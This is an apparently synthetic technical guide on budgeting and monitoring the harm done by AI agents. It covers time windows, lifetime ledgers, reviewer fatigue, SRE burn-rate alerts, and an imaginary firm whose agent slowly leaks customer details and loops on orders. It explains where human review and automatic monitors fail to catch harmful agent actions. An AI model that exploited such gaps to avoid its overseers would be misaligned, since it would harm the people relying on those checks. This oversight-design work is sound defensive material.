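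People who see many requests tend to approve them without much thought. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

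The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither fact easily explains the decline within a session, which is the result that matters most for a reviewer who clears charges all day.

Users do look more closely at some requests. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. A company will probably get better decisions from one clearance request that covers a whole incident than from fifty that each cover one charge.

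The request also has to show the reviewer the consequences of approving it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed everything in advance, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A clearance request should state the harm, the proof of repair, any repair still to be done, and what the agent could do again if the reviewer approves.

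A high approval rate is not a reason to drop the review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, and moving reviewers between tasks. The company can also plant a request with false proof, such as a restored database that lacks its last month of records, and see whether any reviewer rejects it.

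### Reviewers who cannot keep up

Even careful reviewers miss dangerous actions when they have too much to review. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the software sent the reviewer every action, and 42% got through when it sent only the riskiest 64%.

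Those percentages are high partly because Turan chose 125 unusually difficult actions. The result also follows from the assumed decline, which Turan did not measure in people. The same assumption gives a rough estimate for clearing charges. If thirty agents each made ten charges a day and one reviewer had to clear all 300, the reviewer would catch about 32% of false proofs. If scripts settled 270 of the charges, the reviewer would catch about 99% of the false proofs among the remaining 30.

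Reviewers also need written standards, because they may not agree on what is risky. Turan had an AI model judge the actions in three roles. It called 87 of the 125 actions safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one. Human reviewers may differ less or more than these roles did, but without a standard, whether a charge stays on the budget could depend on who is on duty.

When approval requests pile up, the agent should stay stopped, even though that puts pressure on the company to approve them faster. If this happens often, the company can automate more of the checks, add reviewers or give the agent lower-risk work. If old requests were approved automatically after a week, the budget would again free up with time, without human approval.

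### When expiry is enough

Letting a charge against the budget expire works well when the harm will end by a known time whatever anyone does. If a door code stops working at 8 p.m., nobody needs to prove a repair, and a reviewer who had to confirm each expired code would have less attention for the diagnoses. The charge for that code should also expire at 8 p.m., not at midnight or after an average time.

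A time limit can also work for harms that need repair, if the repair is automatic and the company has enough records to know how long the slowest cases take. Suppose monitoring software restarts a failed service and has never taken longer than 40 minutes in several hundred outages. A charge that expires after two hours is then reasonable, as long as an alarm keeps the charge in the ledger if the service is still down.

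Weak suspicion can also fade with time, as it does in FinHarness, because an agent that treated every urgent request as a permanent threat would soon be useless. But when suspicion has led to a block on an irreversible action, a person should review the evidence before the block ends, because an attacker gains too much if a short wait is enough to lift it.

Limits on speed and spending can simply reset, as long as lasting harm is charged to a separate ledger that the reset doesn't affect.

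## Setting several windows for one agent, with a worked example

Most agents need a short window to limit bursts and a long one to limit harm that builds up slowly. A cap of $10 a day alone allows $300 a month, while a cap of $100 a month alone lets an agent spend all $100 in an hour. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the manual for a program that passes companies' requests to AI models, explains how to set both caps on one account. A request then goes through only if spending is below both caps, so the agent can't spend the month's $100 in one day.

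Both of those ledgers still reset to zero, so permanent harm needs a lifetime budget too. The payment company Stripe already lets a business set card limits per purchase, day, week, month, year or "all time". If limits overlap, the strictest one applies, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, and spending on an old card counts toward the limits of its replacement. Spending totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, and fees that arrive later can push spending past a limit.

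The three limits that AWS recommends for agents each cover a day or less. An agent that leaks one customer's details every day could stay within all three for years. AWS also usefully suggests slowing the agent down as its daily budget runs low, and stopping it completely only in runaway sessions.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) combines two time scales in one budget. Each request for extra permissions uses up part of a budget that refills steadily, and it uses up more if the agent has made other requests recently. The increase from each earlier request fades with its own half-life. Suppose a new request adds half the base amount to the next one, and the half-life is an hour. If the agent made one request an hour ago and another two hours ago, the next uses up 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.375 times the base amount. Refused requests count too, so an agent can't keep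 trying without consequence.

### How Google watches one budget over several periods

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use an *error budget*, the number of requests that may fail in a set period. If they promise that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days, the error budget is the other 0.1%. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (service level objectives, which are promises of this kind) recommends watching that one budget over several shorter periods. Each alert depends on the *burn rate*, which is how fast the service is using its budget compared with the pace that would use it up in exactly 30 days.

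| Alert | Long period | Short period | Burn rate | Budget used when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call an engineer now | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% |
| Call an engineer now | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% |
| Deal with it next working day | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% |

The published figures are consistent with each other. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so one hour at a burn rate of 14.4, or 14.4 times the normal pace, uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget. Six hours at a burn rate of 6 use 5%, and 72 hours at a rate of 1 use 10%. Google's sample code also includes an alert for a burn rate of 3 over 24 hours, which uses 10% as well. This fourth alert is not in the table of recommendations.

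Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests an hour. Its budget is 7,200 failures in 30 days, or ten an hour. Then 2% of requests start to fail, which is 200 an hour, or 20 times the budgeted rate (a burn rate of 20). The first alert needs 144 failures within an hour, so it fires after 43 minutes. By then the service has used 2% of its budget, and at this rate the rest would last about 35 more hours. The alert also requires at least 12 failures in the latest five minutes, so it turns off within five minutes of a repair, even though the total for the past hour may stay high for much longer.

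If only 0.2% of requests fail, there are 20 failures an hour, and neither urgent alert ever fires. The three-day alert fires after 36 hours and 720 failures, which leaves engineers 13.5 days before the budget runs out.

With only one alert, engineers can miss serious problems. In Google's example, a one-hour alert set at a burn rate of 36 never fires for a service with a burn rate of 35, even though that service uses its whole 30-day budget in 20.5 hours. A rule that waits for errors to continue for ten minutes misses five-minute outages that recur every ten minutes, even though each one uses almost 12% of the budget.

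### What has to change for an agent

Google's alerts notify a person but don't block anything. An agent's budget needs caps that stop the agent, and lower warning thresholds that notify someone before the agent reaches a cap.

Burn rates also work poorly when events are rare. At ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the 30-day budget and triggers an urgent alert. An agent's serious harms are usually at least that rare, so a company should set warnings by the number of charges against the budget, such as three unexplained messages, instead of by a rate. A failed request is also over once the customer tries again, unlike a leak.

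Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification, applies error budgets to AI agents. Its default window is 30 days, with a warning at a burn rate of 2 and a critical alert at 10, both measured over 24 hours. An agent with a steady burn rate of 1.9 would use up the budget in 16 days without triggering either. When the budget runs out, the default response is one more alert, though a company can choose to slow or isolate the agent instead.

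The draft's formula for the burn rate needs correcting before use, because it divides the share of failures by the allowed share per second rather than by the allowed share itself. Under a 99.5% target, one failure in 1,000 events should give a burn rate of 0.2, but the printed formula gives 518,400. The draft's event record also holds only 100,000 entries by default and drops the oldest without warning, so a busy agent's record may cover much less than 30 days.

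Ready-made tools may not cover long periods. Google Cloud recommends pairing a fast alert with a slow one, but its burn-rate alerts can't look back more than 24 hours. A company that wants to monitor a 90-day ledger may have to write its own check.

### An imaginary firm and its agent

A mid-sized firm uses one agent to answer customer email, change cloud settings and place orders. Every figure in the table is invented except the 122-day detection delay, which is Mandiant's median for espionage, used here because the firm has no figure of its own.

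| Kind of harm | Normal work | Tolerance | Detection delay | Recovery time | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a customer | 100 replies a day, 2% of them wrong | 20 at once | About 4 days | 1 day | Half-life of 5 days |
| Faulty cloud setting | 2 changes a day, 1 in 20 faulty | 20 at once | Up to 7 days (weekly review) | 1 day | Up to 8 days |
| Mistaken order | 4 orders a day at $300 each | $6,000 at once | 3 days (on delivery) | 14 days (for a refund) | 17 days |
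| Customer's details sent to the wrong company | 5 messages a day, each with one customer's details | 30 customers in three years | 122 days | No repair possible | Permanent |

The firm keeps a separate ledger for each row. Mohammadi likewise allows a charge to have several parts, because money, lost data and downtime may have no common unit. Four ledgers are few enough to manage. Google strongly advises against setting alerts separately for each of a hundred services, and groups requests into five classes instead.

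The charge for a setting change is one, for an order it is the full price, and for a message it is the number of customers whose details the message carries. These are worst-case charges, because a single fault can make every order wrong. The charge for a reply is the average harm, 0.02 of a wrong answer. An average is reasonable for many small, unrelated mistakes, but if a faulty template made every reply wrong, the harm would be 50 times the charge.

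### Calculating the windows and caps

The firm first sets daily caps at 1.5 to 2.5 times normal use, to leave room for busy days. It then calculates how much harm could be outstanding if the agent reached its caps every day. An unwanted order lasts 17 days, and because the cap resets at midnight, the agent can use 18 daily caps within that time. At $3,000 a day, that is $54,000, nine times the firm's tolerance.

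| Kind of harm | Daily cap | Worst case with the daily cap alone | Second ledger | Its cap | What removes a charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3 | 26 | Half-life of 5 days | 20 | Time |
| Faulty settings | 5 | 45 | Rolling window of 8 days | 20 | Time, if the weekly review took place |
| Mistaken orders | $3,000 | $54,000 | No time limit | $6,000 | The goods match a request, or the refund arrives |
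| Customers' details | 10 | 10,950 in three years | Lifetime | 30 | A nightly check finds the recipient on the list of current partners |

The second ledger for each kind matches how the harm ends. In normal use, the ledger for wrong answers levels off at about 15, below its cap of 20. The ledger for faulty settings holds 16 changes.

A 17-day rolling window for orders would cover the time the harm lasts, but it would also interrupt ordinary ordering. Ordinary orders cost $1,200 a day, so they would fill a $6,000 ledger in five days, and the agent would then have to wait 12 days before it could order again. Almost all of these orders are correct, though, and the warehouse can confirm this when the goods arrive three days later. If the firm removes each correct order from the ledger on delivery, ordinary orders never take up more than $3,600 of it.

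The same approach makes a lifetime budget workable for customers' details. Most of the agent's messages go to couriers and repair companies that need the details, so these messages do no harm. A nightly script clears each message whose recipient is on the list of current partners. Only messages to other recipients stay in the ledger permanently.

The firm could instead use only daily caps and set them low enough to be safe. That would work for wrong answers and settings, with caps of about 114 replies and two changes a day, although the agent could never do more on busy days. For orders, the safe cap would be $333 a day, or one order. For customers' details, it would work out to one message every five weeks.

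### The agent's first 180 days

Two things go wrong in this example. From day 20, the agent sends the last of each day's five messages with customer details to a repair company the firm no longer uses, and each message exposes a different customer. At noon on day 100, a broken stock record shows empty shelves, and the agent keeps ordering the same goods as fast as its budget allows.

The agent places its ordinary orders at 10 a.m., and the warehouse checks deliveries at 9 a.m. Staff take three days to respond when the agent is blocked or a warning appears. The agent doesn't retry work that the budget blocked.

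The table compares daily caps alone with the matched design, which adds the second ledgers. The last column also includes a warning after three unexplained messages and a temporary allowance for orders.

| Result | Daily reset only | Matched design | Matched design with warning and allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers whose details leaked | 123 | 26 | 5 |
| Of those, still in the ledger after day 180 | 0 | 26 | 5 |
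| Most money outstanding in mistaken orders | $10,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Highest order ledger | $3,000 | $6,000 | $8,400 |
| Messages refused, out of 900 | 0 | 135 | 0 |
| Ordinary orders refused, out of 720 | 12 | 44 | 8 |

The results for wrong answers and faulty settings are the same in all three versions. About 15 wrong answers and at most one faulty setting are outstanding at any time, and the budget blocks no work of either kind.

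In the slow leak, the agent sends five messages a day, which is under the daily cap of ten, so a budget that resets daily never blocks the leak. The firm finds it on day 142, after 123 messages.

Under the matched design, the nightly script clears four messages a day and leaves one. On day 46, the ledger holds 26 unexplained charges, so it has room for only four more, and the agent has to ask about the fifth. The leak stops there, at less than a quarter of the total under the daily reset.

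But the 26 charges are permanent. From then on, the agent can send only four of its five daily messages before each nightly check, which adds up to 135 refusals by day 180. The firm could avoid most of these refusals by running the check every hour, so that harmless messages leave the ledger sooner.

An early warning works even better. The third unexplained message triggers the warning on day 22, and staff correct the address on the morning of day 25, after five disclosures.

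This result depends on an accurate list of partners. If the old repair company were still on it, the script would clear all these messages and the firm would leak 123 customers' details under either design.

If the budget resets daily, the agent has $1,800 left when the burst starts at noon on day 100, and gets another $3,000 at each of the next three midnights. It wastes all $10,800 before staff stop it at 9 a.m. on day 103.

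Under the matched design, the ledger already holds $3,600 of ordinary orders when the fault begins. The agent spends $1,800 before it hits its daily cap, then another $600 at midnight, which fills the ledger. On each of the next two mornings, a day's ordinary orders arrive, which frees $1,200, and the faulty loop spends it at once. The loop spends $4,800 in total, which is within the firm's tolerance.

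The $4,800 then stays in the ledger until the refund on day 117, so the agent can place its ordinary orders on only one day in three. Including the two days when the loop used up the available budget, 44 orders are refused.

A manager who knows that staff have fixed the fault can instead grant an extra $2,400 until day 117, which cuts the refusals to eight. LiteLLM supports budget increases that end on a set date. The design in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* is stricter, because the agent can spend the extra credit only on approved items within the same task.

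The daily cap made little difference here. Without it, the agent would have spent the same $2,400, but all at noon instead of $1,800 at noon and $600 at midnight. The cap would matter more in a burst of messages, which could otherwise use all 30 lifetime units within an hour. Even then, it would help only if staff responded within a day or so, because after two midnights the agent would have used all 30 anyway.

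### Signs that a window is too short

If an agent uses its full budget several windows in a row, the company should find out why. A fault may be using up each new budget, as in the example, where the order budget was full four days in a row, or the cap may be too small for ordinary work. The company can tell which by checking the actions in the ledger. Only a fault, or harm still outstanding at each reset, is a reason to lengthen the window.

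Google's engineers treat repetition similarly. In an example from Google Cloud, one outage uses 70% of a service's 30-day error budget and more than all of its 7-day budget. The policy requires no further escalation if such problems are rare or under control, but the same problem two weeks in a row is grounds for escalating.

Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* sets two triggers that an agent's operator could copy. A team must investigate any single incident that uses more than 20% of a four-week budget. If one class of outage uses more than 20% in a quarter, the team must make fixing it a top priority for the next quarter. A 20% trigger on the lifetime ledger for customers' details would have prompted an investigation after the seventh leak.

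The clearest sign that a window is too short is finding a harm after its charge has expired, because it means the ledger was definitely wrong. Staff should put the charge back as soon as they find the harm.

### Measuring how often charges expire too soon

A company can track this with one figure, the *expired share*:

expired share = harms found after their charge had expired / all harms found

Both counts should include only harms that were still outstanding when someone found them. If a door code and its charge both expired on Monday, the ledger was correct.

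Suppose the firm has found ten such harms, after 2 hours, 5 hours, and 2, 3, 3, 6, 12, 20, 45 and 122 days. The table gives the expired share of these harms under different rolling windows.

| Window | Charges already expired | Expired share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8 | 80% |
| 8 days | 4 | 40% |
| 30 days | 2 | 20% |
| 90 days | 1 | 10% |
| Lifetime | 0 | 0% |

Ten harms are too few for a precise figure. If they were a random sample, an observed share of 40% would be consistent with a true share between 17% and 69%. The uncertainty is greater if several harms came from one task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends treating each task as a cluster when estimating uncertainty, because an agent's steps within a task are related. It also reports that failures tend to begin many steps before any symptom appears, which is another reason to measure each delay from the harmful action.

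The expired share is probably too low, because it leaves out harms that nobody has found. If two such harms were outstanding and older than eight days, the true share for the eight-day window would be 6 out of 12, or 50%. Planted test cases can show roughly how many are missing.

A simple count also gives a small mistake the same weight as a large leak. If the harm found after 45 days exposed 50 customers and each of the others affected one, the expired share under the eight-day window would be 53 of 59 affected customers, or 90%. The firm should calculate the share both by number of harms and by customers affected.

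### Signs that a window is too long

A lifetime budget always has an expired share of zero, so a company that tracked only this figure would keep lengthening its windows. The company also needs to track how much work the budget blocks and how often a person then approves that work.

If the agent is often idle, or managers grant the same exception every week, the budget probably still includes harm that has ended. The company can check this by sampling charges in the ledger. If most of the harms ended long ago, a shorter window or faster clearance would safely free up the budget. A high approval rate alone is weaker evidence, since people often approve requests out of habit.

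An agent can also be idle for reasons other than a window that is too long. In the example, 135 messages were refused because harmless messages weren't checked until night, so the room for ordinary work was running out. The window wasn't too long, since the leaked details were permanent and a shorter window would have hidden them.

### Changing the setting

Switching to a new window can work like a reset if the new ledger starts empty. Suppose the firm replaces its daily reset with the matched design on day 143, just after finding the leak. The new lifetime ledger should start with 123 charges. That is above the cap of 30, so the agent can't send another such message until someone decides how much more risk to accept. Likewise, in LiteLLM, if a team member has already spent $500 and an administrator then sets a $100 budget, the next request fails.

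The firm should also decide in advance who can change a window and on what evidence. Google's *Implementing SLOs* similarly argues that an error budget will be reported but won't guide decisions unless everyone involved has approved the target and there is a process for refining it. Quarterly reviews are sensible for most windows, but the firm should review a window immediately whenever somebody finds a serious harm whose charge had expired.

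### Starting without any data

A company with a new agent has no record of how long the agent's harms last, so it should start with the longest plausible duration for each kind of harm. These starting values are judgments based on the typical and longest known durations.

| Kind of harm | Slowest plausible case | Starting rule | Evidence for a shorter window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | A few days | 7-day rolling window | Monitoring records of the slowest repairs |
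| Wrong answer | Months | 90-day rolling window | Customers' replies to corrections |
| Faulty setting or leaked key | Years | Lifetime, until a test shows the fault is gone | A regular review that also finds planted faults |
| Mistaken order | No refund | Lifetime, until the goods match a request or the money is back | None needed, because clearance already frees the budget |
| Disclosed personal details | Permanent | Lifetime | None, unless the details lose their value |

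At first, long windows are practical only if someone regularly clears charges for actions that proved harmless or whose harm has been repaired. Each clearance also records how long a harm lasted, which is the missing data.

The caps should be just large enough to cover ordinary work that is waiting to be checked. In the example, that would be $3,600 for orders and a limit of five messages with customer details. With those caps, the burst would have wasted $2,400 instead of $4,800, and the leak would have stopped after one customer instead of 26. The agent would have to ask on every busy day, but a tight cap may disrupt routine work less than expected. In Mohammadi's simulation, halving the budget still let 93% of routine purchases through.

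*AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes how Google introduces agents that repair its live services. At first, a person approves each action. An agent may act alone only on well-defined problems, and only after it has shown high precision. The software also rates the risk of each proposed action partly by how much of the error budget is left, so the same action may need approval in a bad month but not in a good one.

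The company should shorten a window only when it has seen enough harms end. Suppose ten harms have all ended within 30 days. At the 95% confidence level, up to 26% of such harms could still last longer, because even at that rate, ten short ones in a row would happen about 5% of the time. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the company would need to see about 60 harms in a row, with separate causes, end within 30 days. If it finds four a month, that takes 15 months.

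A period with no known harm doesn't justify a shorter window, because it gives no information about how long harm lasts. It may not even show that the agent is safe. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates how much use a spotless test record can support when a serious failure requires four steps. The record supports up to 169 attempts if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the first step, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that leaks information often keeps its progress, because whoever received one part of a customer's data still has it when the next part arrives.
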